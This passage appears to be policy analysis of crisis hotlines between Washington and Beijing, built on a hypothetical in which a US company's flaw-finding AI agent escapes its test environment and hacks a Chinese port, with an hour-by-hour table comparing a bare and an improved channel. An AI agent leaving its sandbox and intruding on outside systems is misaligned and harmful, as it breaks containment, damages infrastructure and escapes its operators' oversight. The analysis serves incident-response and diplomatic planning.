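Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. The agent leaves its test environment and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The cranes stop, but nobody is hurt. A bare channel gives the two governments a telephone line and a promise to report serious incidents promptly. The improved channel adds a staffed center on each side, written messages with automatic receipts, a duty to answer questions, and a list of emergency contacts at AI companies.

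| Hour | Bare channel | Improved channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the port's computers | The agent enters the port's computers |
| 2 | The cranes stop, and investigators trace the traffic to American servers | The same |
| 3 | Chinese officials debate whether this is an attack | China sends a written question, and the American center confirms receipt |
| 4 | The company has noticed nothing | The center's call prompts the company to search its logs, and it stops the agent |
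| 5 | The company has noticed nothing | Washington reports an unauthorized AI agent and lists the servers to block |
| 6 | The company finds the agent and stops it, and its lawyers discuss whether they must report | The port begins to restore its systems |
| 20 | The company tells the federal government | Washington sends a fuller account |
| 26 | An American official calls Beijing, and nobody answers | The two centers compare records |
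| 74 | Beijing returns the call | Experts begin a joint review |

Under the bare channel, internal delay is 14 hours and disclosure delay is six hours. The company may still have complied with California's law. Under the improved channel, the company tells the government almost immediately, and Washington takes an hour to write to Beijing. Most of the time is saved because China's question prompts the company to look for an incident it had missed.

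China might not believe the notice, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The list of servers would help, since Chinese engineers could block them and see whether the damage stopped, but it would not prove that nobody in Washington had given an order. A receipt would still show that the message had arrived, without committing Beijing to anything. Freeman and McFarland favor a system of receipts, an idea they credit to Christian Ruhl, because a Chinese official who lacked the authority to reply could still confirm that the message had arrived.

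If a Chinese AI agent had stopped an American port, the improved channel would probably be slower. The company might consult city officials first, and the duty officer in Beijing could not admit anything without approval. The two governments could shorten the wait by agreeing on a few coded texts in advance, as Washington and Moscow did in 1976. One text might state only that an AI system on the sender's territory was acting without government orders. Before any crisis began, leaders would have to authorize the officer to send it.

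The port stopped operating two hours after the break-in, too soon for either channel to prevent it. If China's defenses had automatically struck back at the American servers within minutes, the notice at hour five would have come after the exchange it was meant to prevent. If the company had caught the agent before it left the test environment, China would have had nothing to ask about, and Washington would probably have sent no notice under either arrangement.
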